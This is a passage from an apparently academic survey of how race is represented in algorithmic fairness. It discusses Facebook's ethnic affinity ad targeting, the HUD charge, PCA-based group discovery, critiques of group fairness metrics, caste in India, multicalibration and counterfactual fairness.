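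COMPAS is type A on all three questions. A revised version that used each defendant's race to equalize false positive rates would become type B, although most critics of COMPAS would prefer it. The types therefore indicate which risk to look for, not whether a system is just. To decide that, an analyst also has to judge whether the project is racist, anti-racist or neither, as Omi and Winant require.

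The checklist uses the term "racial project" more narrowly than Omi and Winant do. Benthall and Haynes reserve it for software that engages racial categories in some way, and think that blind software reflects inequality without taking part in it. Omi and Winant treat colour-blindness as an interpretation of race, so under their theory a bank that deliberately kept race out of its lending program would also have a racial project. Hanna and colleagues apply the term to any operationalization of race, including those by fairness researchers. The narrow usage is easier to apply, since an analyst can search code and documents for racial categories, but it is rather lenient towards the designers of blind systems.

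### Facebook's ethnic affinity categories

Benthall and Haynes try out their checklist on "ethnic affinity", a Facebook advertising feature that let advertisers in the United States target three groups: African American, US Hispanic and Asian American. Facebook's software assigned users to these groups based on their activity, such as the pages they liked, without asking for their race. Phan and Wark (2021) recount in *What personalisation can do for you!* that the company insisted the groups recorded an interest in a culture, and that a person with African American affinity was not necessarily Black.

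In October 2016 ProPublica bought a Facebook advertisement aimed at people looking for a house and excluded everyone in certain groups that Facebook had created to represent users' racial affiliations, although the Fair Housing Act forbids racial discrimination in housing advertisements. Benthall and Haynes conclude that Facebook's effort to discover and represent these affiliations was a racial project, but neither a racist nor an anti-racist one. By passing the groups on to advertisers, Facebook let them pursue their own projects, some of which could be racist and illegal.

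This verdict has some merit. A clinic could have used the groups to reach Black users about sickle cell disease, and Facebook argued that the feature helped include underrepresented communities. If selling shampoo to Black women is neither racist nor anti-racist, a tool for finding potential buyers could also be neither.

But Facebook's conduct over the following years makes the verdict harder to defend. Benthall and Haynes write that the company pulled the feature after the scandal. According to Phan and Wark, however, it said in late 2016 that it would block the categories for housing, employment and credit advertisements, renamed them "multicultural affinity" and kept selling them. In November 2017 ProPublica placed another discriminatory housing advertisement. Facebook did not remove the categories until August 2020, when it said it was dropping options that advertisers seldom used. Omi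 and Winant's test does not depend on motive, so Facebook can't avoid the charge by pointing out that the advertisers made the choices. But ProPublica's advertisements were tests, so they showed what the tool allowed, not how often landlords used it.

McEwan (2024), in *Stuff (is something) White People Like*, points out that Facebook never offered a white affinity group. Advertisers could exclude the African American group directly, while white users were part of the general audience, the default from which the other groups were distinguished.

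In one of Facebook's own success stories, which followed the same pattern, Universal Pictures used the groups to show different trailers for *Straight Outta Compton*, a 2015 film about the rap group N.W.A. A Universal executive explained that the "general population", meaning people who were neither African American nor Hispanic, did not know N.W.A. Phan and Wark compared the trailers and found that the general one called N.W.A. "The World's Most Dangerous Group" and focused on guns and clashes with police. The one for African Americans presented the musicians as people who lived in a dangerous place and protested against it. Universal was partly adjusting to what each audience already knew, but it was also showing white viewers a more threatening picture of Black men than it showed Black viewers.

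The most serious challenge to the verdict concerns how the platform delivers advertisements. In March 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) accused Facebook itself of discrimination. HUD's *Charge of Discrimination* separates advertising into a targeting phase and a delivery phase. In the targeting phase, the advertiser uses Facebook's tools to choose who is eligible to see an advertisement. These tools included a map on which advertisers could draw a red line around areas to exclude, and attributes such as "Hijab Fashion" and "Hispanic Culture". In the delivery phase, Facebook alone decides which eligible users see the advertisement. HUD alleged that Facebook based these decisions, and the price of reaching each user, partly on sex and close proxies for other protected characteristics, such as the pages a person visited. As a result, an advertiser who wanted a diverse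 audience might not get one.

This was an accusation, not a court's finding. HUD also alleged that Facebook "inevitably recreates groupings defined by their protected class". HUD was describing how Facebook's machine learning grouped users in general and did not mention the ethnic affinity categories, though McEwan takes the phrase to be about them. An analyst using the checklist could find the racial names in those categories, but the delivery system as HUD described it contains no racial category. The checklist would therefore classify it as type A, a blind system that at worst reflects inequality, even though HUD compared it to an advertiser who excludes people by race on purpose.

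"Neither racist nor anti-racist" may be a fair description of the three labels when Facebook introduced them, but it doesn't fit a business that sold advertisers the means to exclude people, kept selling it after reporters had exposed the problem, and allegedly excluded some people itself. Advertisers could also still exclude people after Facebook removed the labels. Phan and Wark cite a study in which 98% of the users interested in one Spanish-language news source also had Hispanic affinity, so an advertiser could use interest in that source instead of the label.

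### Recording who assigned the label

Facebook's groups also illustrate why Benthall and Haynes want notes beside every race label. A note might record that Facebook's software assigned "African American affinity" to a user in March 2016 based on the pages the user had liked. For a defendant in Broward County, it might record that a deputy chose "Black" from six options at the jail. Without these notes, an analyst could merge the two sets of labels and treat them as one variable.

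Benthall and Haynes want the notes to cover political context as well. Officials who followed the one-drop rule in a certain place and year will have labelled more people Black than officials who let people choose several races, and a researcher who knows this can account for it. Such notes take little effort to write for new data, but for old data it is often too late, as in Broward County. The notes also don't settle which label to use when two well-documented labels conflict.

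### Finding segregated groups without race labels

Documenting a racial label doesn't resolve the dilemma, because the label is still racial. Benthall and Haynes therefore propose using software to identify which groups a society has separated, without using racial categories, and then using those groups as the protected attribute A in the usual fairness metrics.

Sociologists often measure residential segregation with the dissimilarity index:

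D = ½ Σ |wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B|

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of white and Black residents in tract i (a small area of a city), W and B are the totals for the whole city, and the sum runs over all tracts. Suppose a city has two tracts. One holds 90% of the white residents and 10% of the Black residents, and the other holds the remaining 10% and 90%. The difference is 0.8 in each tract, so D is half of 1.6, or 0.8, meaning that 80% of one group would have to move for the two groups to have the same distribution. Critics of the index complain that its value depends on where the tract boundaries are drawn. Benthall and Haynes object that computing it requires first labelling everyone by race.

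Their alternative uses principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighted combination of variables on which cases differ most. For each person, a researcher records yes-or-no traits related to appearance (perhaps judged from photographs), class and national origin. The researcher adds up the traits of everyone in each tract, normalizes the totals and finds the combination that varies most between tracts, which is the first principal component. Each person gets a score on this component, and a threshold on that score divides the population into groups.

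A small example shows how this works. Take two traits and four tracts of equal size:

| Tract | Share with darker skin | Share with low income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Across the tracts, each trait has an average share of 0.5 and a variance of 0.125, and the covariance between them is 0.12. Because the variances are equal, the first component gives both traits the same weight. Its variance is 0.125 + 0.12 = 0.245, which accounts for 98% of the total of 0.25. A person's score is the number of traits they have minus the sum of the two averages, which is 1. Someone with darker skin and a low income scores 1, and someone with neither trait scores −1. A darker-skinned person who is not poor scores 0, exactly on the threshold, and so does a poor person with lighter skin.

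The method has found the segregation correctly, but it can't separate race from class in a city segregated by both. Benthall and Haynes themselves cite evidence that shows why this is a serious limitation. The economist Raj Chetty and colleagues found that Black children had lower rates of upward mobility than white children even when they lived on the same block and their parents had comparable incomes, education and wealth. The gap came entirely from boys. A fairness metric that puts well-off Black people in the same position as poor white people will miss this disadvantage. The second component separates these two groups, but it accounts for only 2% of the variance, so an analyst would normally discard it. An analyst who kept it because it tracked skin colour would be using race to choose the groups.

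The result also depends on how the tract totals are scaled. Benthall and Haynes write that they should be "normalized" but do not say how, and the example divides them by the number of residents. If each tract's pair of numbers were instead scaled to the same length, which is another common meaning of the word, the first component would separate tract 3 from tract 4 and put the two darker and poorer tracts near the middle, so it would not show the segregation at all.

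Benthall and Haynes sketch a similar method for social networks, in which the researcher adds up the traits of each pair of connected people and looks for the combination of traits that varies most between pairs. This method can rank an irrelevant trait above one that completely segregates people. Suppose everyone has the same number of friends, and half the population has a trait that plays no part in friendship. The trait's variance across pairs is 0.5. If one person in ten has another trait, and these people befriend only each other, that trait's variance is 0.36. Benthall and Haynes also suggest measuring how far the resulting groups keep to themselves. This would show that the irrelevant trait does not divide the network, but it would not find the segregated group.

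The method still depends partly on race, because Benthall and Haynes choose appearance, class and ancestry on the grounds that people use these to assign races. It also requires more intrusive data than asking people to tick a box for their race. A bank would have to judge its customers' skin colour from photographs, which many legal systems restrict.

### Objections to race-like groups

Hanna and colleagues agree with most of Benthall and Haynes's criticism of race labels, and they like fitting a measure to a particular inequality. But they think replacing racial categories with inferred ones would be a serious mistake, because race still affects how people are treated. For example, a landlord who turns away a Black tenant is responding to the race he sees, not to the tenant's score on a principal component.

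Hanna and colleagues also object that residential segregation is only one context. Race works differently in courts, schools and workplaces, and groups that a researcher derives from housing patterns may not be meaningful there. The network method only partly addresses this objection because it also measures separation, and a judge can sentence Black and white defendants differently whether or not they live apart.

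Their remaining objection is that people will interpret race-like groups as races, whatever researchers call them. Geneticists have warned against equating genetic ancestry with race, but customers of DNA-testing companies do it anyway. People also took Facebook's affinity categories to mean ethnicity, although the company insisted they did not. This objection is the most serious because the whole purpose of the proposal was to avoid reifying race. Groups discovered by software might seem even more natural than census categories, because people know who created the census categories.

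Benthall and Haynes acknowledge that the components might not correspond to anything people recognize as race, in which case critics could say that the method does not address racial inequality. They suggest testing this by collecting both race labels and traits for the same people and checking how well the components capture the labels. But they also say that a mismatch might reveal a previously unrecognized form of discrimination, which they would count as a benefit. If either result is welcome, the test can't really count against the method. A researcher would need separate evidence that members of the newly discovered group were worse off because of how others treated them.

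The method usefully adapts to local patterns of segregation, so a researcher in Brazil or Japan would not have to import American categories. But Benthall and Haynes only sketched it, without building or testing it, and no implementation appears to have been published since. Later researchers have mainly taken up the criticism of racial categories. For example, *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021), a study of racial labels in computer vision, cites Benthall and Haynes, along with Hanna and colleagues, as critics of such labels.

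### Can data processing create new races?

In *Racial Formations as Data Formations*, Phan and Wark (2021) draw on Paul Gilroy, a theorist of race who argued in the 1990s that medical imaging ought to help people give up the idea of race, because all bodies look the same in an MRI scan. They note that old forms of racism tend to persist, but they take from Gilroy the idea that race depends on the techniques people use to represent it. Platforms now sort users by taste, interests and location, on a scale that nobody can see. Most critics of such systems argue that they reproduce past inequality because they learn from biased data. Phan and Wark argue that large-scale processing also produces new racial formations.

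Ethnic affinity gives this claim mixed support. Membership of the groups was new, since a white fan of hip-hop could have African American affinity and a Black user with other tastes might not. But the groups' names were familiar from the census, and advertisers wanted the groups largely because they expected to find people of those races in them. It is harder to call an unnamed cluster of users who like the same pages a racial formation in Omi and Winant's sense, because nobody has interpreted it as a race and it has no connection to visible bodies.

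Phan and Wark have a good point, though, that people can't resist a classification they don't know about. Mexican Americans could protest against the 1930 census because the word "Mexican" was printed on the form, but people whom a platform has grouped by their behaviour usually don't know that the group exists.

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a legal article, makes a related argument about programmers. Those who want a race-blind system often try to remove both race and its proxies, such as postcodes. According to the article, no formal property makes a variable a proxy, so programmers now make decisions that once belonged to judges. In Thind's case, the court of appeals asked the Supreme Court whether "a high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood" from Amritsar was white, which made caste, ancestry and birthplace possible evidence of race. Modern courts have also been inconsistent, treating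 ancestry and location as proxies but not certain hairstyles strongly associated with race. The law gives programmers little guidance on such questions, yet their answers can create classes of people whom institutions then treat differently.

### Racial projects and bias

Engineers usually call problems like Facebook's "bias". In statistics, bias is a systematic departure from the correct value, so the term suggests that better measurement would fix the problem. McEwan objects that when a company describes racial harm as a technical error, it does not question its system of racial classification and gives itself another chance to show its technical skill. In *Digital Griots, Wampum Codes, and Choreo-Robotics*, Elam uses the idea of racial formation to examine how companies, governments and philanthropists interpret "bias", and criticizes them for treating race as a data point.

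If Facebook had improved its ethnic affinity labels until they matched every user's self-identified race, the labels would have had no statistical bias, and a landlord could have used them to exclude Black house hunters with perfect accuracy. Explaining what is wrong with this requires describing what the groups meant to advertisers and who lost access to housing as a result. These correspond to the two parts of Omi and Winant's definition of a racial project, and the labels' error rate doesn't measure either of them.

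"Bias" is still a more useful concept than "racial project" for some purposes, because people can measure bias. HUD supported its charge against Facebook by alleging that the company showed housing advertisements to audiences of tens of thousands who were nearly all men or nearly all women. Calling the delivery system a racial project would not have produced a figure like that, or a threshold for when a difference between groups is large enough to break the law.

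## The argument that group fairness metrics flatten race

Engineers usually measure bias with group fairness metrics. In 2020, Hanna and colleagues, then at Google, objected that these metrics produce a number by leaving out much of what race is, though the researchers didn't want to give up measurement.

In outline, their argument goes like this:

1. Race has several dimensions, including how people see themselves and how others see them. These can conflict for the same person, and they matter for different outcomes.
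2. Race is relational. Institutions place groups above or below one another, and belonging to a race consists partly in having such a position.
3. Group fairness metrics represent race as one variable with a few values, and treat those values as interchangeable.
4. A metric may therefore use the wrong dimension, and it leaves out the ranking of the groups.
5. So a program can pass the test while the injustice behind the test continues, and researchers who rely on the test are more likely to reify race.

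Much of the field does treat race as one variable with a few values. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a theoretical paper, covers only a single protected attribute with two values and leaves more groups to future work. The criticism that fairness metrics treat groups as interchangeable comes from outside computer science. Hanna and colleagues take it partly from Gloria Ladson-Billings and William Tate, who criticized an approach to education that assumed "all difference is both analogous and equivalent". They also cite the geographer Katherine McKittrick, who wrote of a "flattened geography" that hides what is particular to the oppression of Black women.

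The conclusion is the least secure part of the argument because Hanna and colleagues report no case in which a program met a fairness metric but left the people it disadvantaged no better off. They also combine three complaints: that metrics lose the dimensions of race, the hierarchy between groups, and the context in which people drew up the categories. Each complaint needs different evidence, and a researcher could answer one without answering the others.

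### Lost dimensions

The sociologist Wendy Roth (2016), in *The multiple dimensions of race*, argues that people use the word "race" for several variables that are correlated but distinct, and that the choice among them can change how much inequality a study finds. Hanna and colleagues adapt a table of hers that matches each dimension to the outcomes it suits:

| Dimension | Usual measurement | Outcomes it suits |
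|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | An open question about how people see themselves | Voting, political mobilization, social networks |
| Racial self-classification | A question with a fixed list of answers, as on a census form | Population change, rates of disease |
| Observed race, from appearance | An interviewer's first impression | Racial profiling, discrimination in public places |
| Observed race, from interaction | An interviewer's judgement after hearing the person's accent or name | Discrimination in work and housing |
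| Reflected race | A question such as "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination, how people come to identify themselves |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair texture and other visible features | Discrimination, segregation, treatment by courts and doctors |

Roth also includes racial ancestry, which Hanna and colleagues leave out because of the objections to equating genetic ancestry with race.

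An auditor who measures the wrong dimension of race can underestimate discrimination. Suppose a landlord rejects 60% of the applicants he takes to be Black and 40% of everyone else, a gap of 20 points. He takes 80% of the applicants who identify as Black to be Black, along with 5% of those who don't. An auditor who has only self-identified race will find rejection rates of 56% and 41%, a gap of 15 points. The auditor underestimates the gap by a quarter, even though every applicant answered truthfully.

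Long-standing statistical methods for correcting errors in a variable usually assume that the recorded value approximates a true one. A defender of the metrics could propose using these methods when racial labels conflict, but an applicant who identifies as Black and whom the landlord takes to be white has two accurate labels. The landlord's perception suits a study of his decisions, as a police officer's perception suits a study of searches, but the applicant's own answer suits a study of how she votes.

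*Capturing Complexity in the United States* (2012) reports that most surveys treat self-identification and classification by others as interchangeable, and that using both reveals more complicated patterns of advantage. Saperstein, Kizer and Penner (2015), in *Making the Most of Multiple Measures*, set out four ways to analyse two dimensions of race together. Fairness researchers could do the same. An auditor who has both measures can compute demographic parity for each one, or for a combined group such as applicants who identify as Hispanic but whom the landlord takes to be white. The formula allows this, so the loss of dimensions comes from the data and from researchers' habits. That loss is still hard to undo because most datasets have only one race column.

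### Lost hierarchy

The complaint about hierarchy concerns the formulas themselves. Hanna and colleagues write that group fairness criteria "deny the hierarchical nature" of social groups. This claim follows easily from the criteria's definitions, though Hanna and colleagues don't derive it.

Let m(a) be the statistic that a metric compares, such as the share of group a that receives the prediction 1, or the group's false positive rate. With two groups, researchers usually measure unfairness by the absolute gap:

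G = |m(0) − m(1)|

Now swap the names, so that everyone in group 0 moves to group 1 and everyone in group 1 moves to group 0. The statistic for the new group 0 is the old m(1), and the statistic for the new group 1 is the old m(0). The new gap is

G′ = |m(1) − m(0)| = G

To compare more than two groups, researchers often take the largest value minus the smallest. Fairlearn, an open-source software library, defines its demographic parity difference this way. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) measures equalized odds by adding two such differences, one for true positive rates and one for false positive rates. Shuffling the group names changes neither the largest value nor the smallest, so it can't change the result.

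The false positive rates of COMPAS were 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants, a gap of 21.4 percentage points. The gap would be the same size if the two rates were reversed. The size of the gap therefore doesn't show which group the tool treated worse, let alone that Florida once segregated Black people by law.

An analyst can recover the direction by dropping the absolute value. AIF360, a toolkit that IBM released, subtracts the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's. For the overall rate of higher-risk scores in Broward County, this gives +24 points if the analyst enters white defendants as the privileged group and −24 if the analyst enters Black defendants. The sign shows which group the tool flags more often, but the analyst has to know which group is privileged and that being flagged is harmful. A difference of +24 in loan approvals would favour the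 unprivileged group. An older version of AIF360's documentation includes an instruction to take the absolute value when scoring models by such a difference, which discards the direction. AIF360 also counts everyone outside the privileged group as unprivileged, so Black, Hispanic and Asian defendants would become a single group.

Some researchers build the ranking into their vocabulary. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, call A the "marginalization attribute" and set it to 1 for marginalized people and 0 for everyone else. Their equations are the usual ones, though, and would hold equally well with the numbers reversed. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) instead uses the larger group in the data as the reference group and compares the smaller one to it. In Broward County that would make Black defendants the reference group, because police arrest so many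 of them.

The symmetry has some advantages. American employment law protects white workers as well as Black ones, and a symmetric metric can detect a disparity against a group nobody expected to be worse off. People who disagree about which groups society disadvantages can still agree on the size of a gap. And when ProPublica printed both error rates next to the names of the groups, readers could draw on their own knowledge of the history that the formula leaves out.

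The symmetry is more harmful when engineers try to minimize a gap. They could close the 21.4-point gap by wrongly flagging more white defendants until their rate matched the 44.9% for Black defendants, which would help no Black defendant. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes requiring the same minimum level of performance for every group, however small. If the limit on false positives were 25%, COMPAS would fail both before and after the change. This standard blocks that way of closing the gap, but it is also unaffected by swapping the groups' names, so it doesn't record which group is subordinated.

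### Lost context: caste in India

Hanna and colleagues want researchers to ask where their categories came from and whether they suit the place and institution under study. India is a useful test because much of its inequality follows divisions that American categories don't include. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who had worked with marginalized Indian communities or on social justice for at least ten years. They describe castes as ranked identities that people are born into and marry within. By their figures, 17% of Indians are Dalits, whom the caste system places at the bottom, and 8% are Adivasis, members of indigenous tribes.

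An American auditor's list of races would cover none of this. Entering caste as the protected attribute A solves only part of the problem, because the proxies differ too. Surnames often reveal caste. Postcodes reveal less than they do in segregated American cities, because many contain both slums and expensive houses. Skin tone corresponds only weakly to Indian groups. The same fact can also mean opposite things in different parts of India. One researcher said that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai, but "If rural, you're the richest in town."

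Fairness metrics also assume that each record belongs to one person. A researcher told Sambasivan and colleagues about women who expected lenders to score women lower, so they took out loans in male relatives' names and repaid the loans themselves. The women's reliable repayment was therefore recorded as the men's. A lender who used such data to check equal opportunity between men and women would be comparing the wrong people, even with a carefully chosen metric.

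Nearly all the interviewees brought up reservations, the quotas that India's constitution allows for Dalits, Adivasis and other disadvantaged groups. These cover between 30% and 80% of places, depending on the policy. Unlike a fairness metric, a reservation changes if the names of the groups are swapped. A rule that sets aside university places for Dalits becomes a different rule if it sets them aside for Brahmins. So a formal rule can take hierarchy into account, as long as it names the groups. But officials then have to decide who belongs to each group, which leads to disputes.

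Sambasivan and colleagues rely on interviews and published reports, so they can show where American methods would go wrong but not by how much. They also warn that adapting a model's categories to India can be superficial when the people who build the model live so differently from the people it affects. In one of their examples, police in eight states used a Western face-recognition system that its makers had retrained on photographs of Indian film stars, who are mostly fair-skinned.

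Categories can also fit badly within one country. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, notes that American Indians and Alaska Natives make up about 3% of the US population but 22% of Alaska's. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools and lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. That rule could exclude Native applicants from audits in much of the country but would rarely do so in Alaska.

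### From race to racism

Hanna and colleagues ask researchers to begin by explaining why race is relevant to the system they are studying. If it is, they should say which dimension of race they need, where the categories came from and who assigned people to them, and should collect more than one measure if they can. For photographs, which labellers can classify only by appearance, Hanna and colleagues favour groups based on phenotype, such as the skin tones that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used to audit commercial face-analysis software, but they warn against equating phenotype with race. They also worry about detailed measurements of faces, like those in a dataset from IBM, because earlier scientists used such measurements to infer people's character and justify racism. They want researchers to start from the injustices that the affected groups identify, as some public health researchers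 do by working with communities.

Critics who make this argument prefer disaggregated analysis, in which researchers report results separately for each group, to group fairness metrics. The two are more alike than this preference suggests, since ProPublica's error rates for Black and white defendants are a disaggregated analysis and equalized odds compares the same numbers. The main difference is in how people use them. Readers of a disaggregated analysis can ask why the rates differ, while engineers given equal rates as a target only have to make them equal. That is a good reason to be careful with targets, but the problem is then more with how people use metrics than with the mathematics.

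The most ambitious recommendation is to study the effects of racism rather than those of race. An analyst who holds the attribute view may record the base rates in Broward County, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, as a difference between two kinds of people. An analyst who studies racism would look for causes of that difference, such as heavier patrols in Black neighbourhoods or employers who turn away Black applicants with criminal records. Hanna and colleagues point out that epidemiologists increasingly study how racism, rather than race, damages health.

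Hanna and colleagues' example from computing is predictive policing, in which software uses past police records to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved. They cite a review of 13 jurisdictions by Rashida Richardson and colleagues, and report that in nine of them the software took in data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. This is a strong reason to distrust the predictions, and finding it did not require computing the software's error rates by race.

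Investigators still need racial categories to show that policing is biased. The Justice Department reported in 2015 that Black people made up 67% of residents in Ferguson, Missouri, but 85% of the drivers whom police stopped. Studying racism changes what researchers try to explain, but they will usually still need a race column in their data, which is one reason Hanna and colleagues would keep it.

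### Protecting many overlapping groups

Computer scientists had partly answered the criticism that the categories are crude before Hanna and colleagues made it. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) observed that a program calibrated for a group can still treat people within it badly. Suppose half the members of a poor community each have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, and the other half a 30% chance. A lender that gives everyone there a score of 60% is perfectly calibrated for the community as a whole. But if it lends only to people who score above 70%, it rejects the whole community, including those with a 90% chance of repaying.

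Their remedy, multicalibration, requires a program to be calibrated on every group in a large collection C. Let p*(i) be the actual probability of the outcome for person i. For each group S in C and each score v, apart from a small share of cases,

|v − average of p*(i) over the members of S who score v| ≤ α

where α is the error that the researcher will tolerate. The groups may overlap. C could contain, for example, every group that someone can define by combining four recorded attributes. With 20 yes-or-no attributes to choose from, that makes 77,520 groups. If the lender's data show who has a steady job, and the good borrowers are the ones who do, the flat score of 60% will fail the test.

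Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also show that a program can learn to meet this requirement from a limited number of examples. In the simplest version of their result, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding groups requires few extra examples. But the number is also inversely proportional to the sixth power of the smallest group's share of the population, so halving that share multiplies the number by 64. They improve on this figure, but smaller groups still require more examples.

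Multicalibration can restore some of the lost dimensions. If the records contain both self-identified and observed race, C can include the group of people who identify as Hispanic but whom police see as white. Multicalibration doesn't restore the hierarchy, because it gives every group the same guarantee. It also takes the outcomes in the data as given. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that they address discrimination that arises while a program learns, not bias already in the data. If police arrest people more readily in Black neighbourhoods, a multicalibrated program will predict those arrests accurately.

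The method can protect only groups that a program can identify from the data it has. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, study what happens when race is missing and a researcher has to rely on imputation. No method can then guarantee multicalibration for the true groups, but they prove an upper limit on the error. The limit is easiest to see for multiaccuracy, a weaker requirement that concerns only a program's average error on each group, multiplied by the group's share of the population:

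error on the true group ≤ error on the imputed group + min(e, √(MSE × e))

Here e is the share of people whose membership the imputation gets wrong, and MSE is the program's mean squared error.

Suppose a group makes up 12% of the population, the MSE is 0.16, and the imputation is wrong for 2% of people. The added term is 0.02. Dividing by 0.12 gives about 0.17, so the program's predictions for the group could be off by up to 17 percentage points on average, even if they look perfect for the imputed group. If the imputation is wrong for 10% of people, the limit rises to 83 points, which is too loose to be useful. The theorem also doesn't help with choosing a dimension of race, because the "true" group is whatever label the researcher would have liked to have.

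### Race, sex and age in the same formula

Hanna and colleagues complain that group fairness metrics treat racial groups as interchangeable, and Wang makes a similar complaint about attributes such as race and gender. Fairness papers often introduce the protected attribute A as "race or gender" and never return to the difference between them, as though a method for detecting racism would automatically work for sexism.

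Wang collects examples where what holds for one group does not hold for another. The Bogardus scale, a questionnaire from 1925, measures racial prejudice partly by asking whether people would marry a member of another group. The same question would not measure sexism, because a heterosexual man's willingness to marry a woman reveals nothing about whether he is sexist. One benchmark for language models gathered stereotypes, such as that women do not belong in science, and applied each of them to every group on its list. It therefore counts the claim that Asians do not belong in science as a stereotype, although the familiar stereotype is nearly the opposite. American law also treats race and sex differently. A government that classifies people by race must show a compelling interest and use narrowly tailored means, while for sex it needs only an important interest and means substantially related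 to it. A fairness correction that uses the protected attribute could therefore be lawful for sex but unlawful for race.

Some experiments support Wang's position. Wang cites studies in which programs built to detect hate speech against a particular group did better than general ones. Another study compared 19 methods for coping with differences between training and test data, and found that their results varied from one attribute to another. But Wang also concedes that comparing wages works for almost any group, and that applying an existing method to disability can draw attention to people whom researchers have ignored. Wang asks only that researchers justify moving a method from one attribute to another. This requirement is reasonable but not very strict, since a single sentence might satisfy it.

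Focusing on particular groups can also reduce the number that researchers have to compare, which helps because the usual measure, the gap between the highest and lowest group rates, tends to grow by chance as groups are added. Suppose a program flags people at random with a probability of 50%, and each group has 100 members. The expected gap is about 6 points with two groups and about 15 with ten, although the program treats everyone the same. Wang recommends choosing groups according to the law and history of the setting, and cites the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who introduced intersectionality by comparing only Black and white women and men.

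Researchers often test language models for fairness by changing the group named in a question and requiring the same answer. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* and found that 32 were based on the idea that a fair model treats groups identically. They also wrote questions whose right answer depends on the group, and models often answered them badly. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) dispute the usual explanation that models can't recognize relevant differences. They think models fall back on equal treatment because it is easier than deciding whether a difference matters and what follows from it. Splitting the task into those two steps helped models recognize relevant differences more often than any rival method did in 28 of 40 comparisons across ten models. But giving a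 model the correct answer to the first step sometimes made its final decision worse.

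## Can race be changed while everything else stays the same?

Group fairness metrics compare one set of people with another, but someone who suspects discrimination often wants to know about a single case, such as whether a Black applicant would have got the job if she had been white. Since 2017, computer scientists have built definitions of fairness around such questions. To answer one, they have to decide what else about the applicant would have been different if she had been white. Critics who hold the relational conception of race doubt that the usual methods can determine this.

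### Counterfactual fairness

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed that a prediction for a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal models to work out what the prediction would have been. A model contains observable variables, such as A and X, and unrecorded background factors U. Each observable variable has an equation that determines its value from its causes. Researchers usually draw the model as a diagram, with an arrow from A to X if A is a cause of X.

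Let Ŷ(a′) be the prediction a person would have received if A had been a′. Counterfactual fairness requires, for every prediction y and every other group a′, that

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides are about people who actually belong to group a and have the features x. Demographic parity instead compares them with the actual members of the other group.

Kusner and colleagues give an example from car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one race also like red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. Suppose a driver's liking for red cars is X = U + A, where U is aggressiveness and A is 1 for that race and 0 for everyone else. A driver of that race has X = 3. Three steps give the value X would have had if she had been of another race. Abduction infers the background factor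 from her data, which gives U = 3 − 1 = 2. Action changes A to 0. Prediction recalculates whatever depends on A, so X falls to 2. An insurer that sets prices by X alone would therefore charge her more than if she had been of another race, so its prices are not counterfactually fair, even though it doesn't use race. An insurer that uses X − A gets 2 in both cases, but it has to know her race.

This calculation holds only the background factors fixed and changes everything that race causes. The simplest way to satisfy the definition is therefore to use only variables that race does not cause. A lender that believes race affects schooling, income and address will find few of those in its records. Kusner and colleagues mention variants that permit some effects of race and forbid others, but someone then has to decide which effects are acceptable.

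It is also unclear how much counterfactual fairness adds to demographic parity. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any program that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change will make any program that satisfies demographic parity satisfy counterfactual fairness too. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disagrees. Suppose, for example, that U is the toss of a fair coin, and a program approves white applicants who get heads and Black applicants who get tails. It satisfies demographic parity because it approves half of each group, but it violates counterfactual fairness because every applicant would have received the opposite decision had their race been different. Rosenblatt could correctly reply that approving everyone who gets heads would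 fix this, but only someone who knows U can tell that the program needs fixing.

Counterfactual claims about race presuppose a model of how a person's life depends on race. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that researchers must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one.

### Causal diagrams and modularity

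The standard teaching example concerns sex. In the 1970s the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate school and 35% of the women. Within departments the gap disappeared, and some admitted women at slightly higher rates. Women had applied more often to departments with few places for each applicant. Pearl represents this with two equations, where S is sex, D is the department and Y is admission:

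D = f(S)

Y = g(S, D)

Sex affects admission indirectly, through the choice of department, and perhaps also directly. To find the direct effect, a researcher changes sex (S) in the second equation while holding department (D) constant, as if every applicant had applied to mathematics and only the sex on the form varied. Pearl regards this direct effect as intentional discrimination.

The procedure depends on modularity, the assumption that each causal link in a model can be changed without altering the others. The researcher cuts the link between sex and department and assumes that admissions officers would respond to sex as before. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that this assumption fails for social categories.

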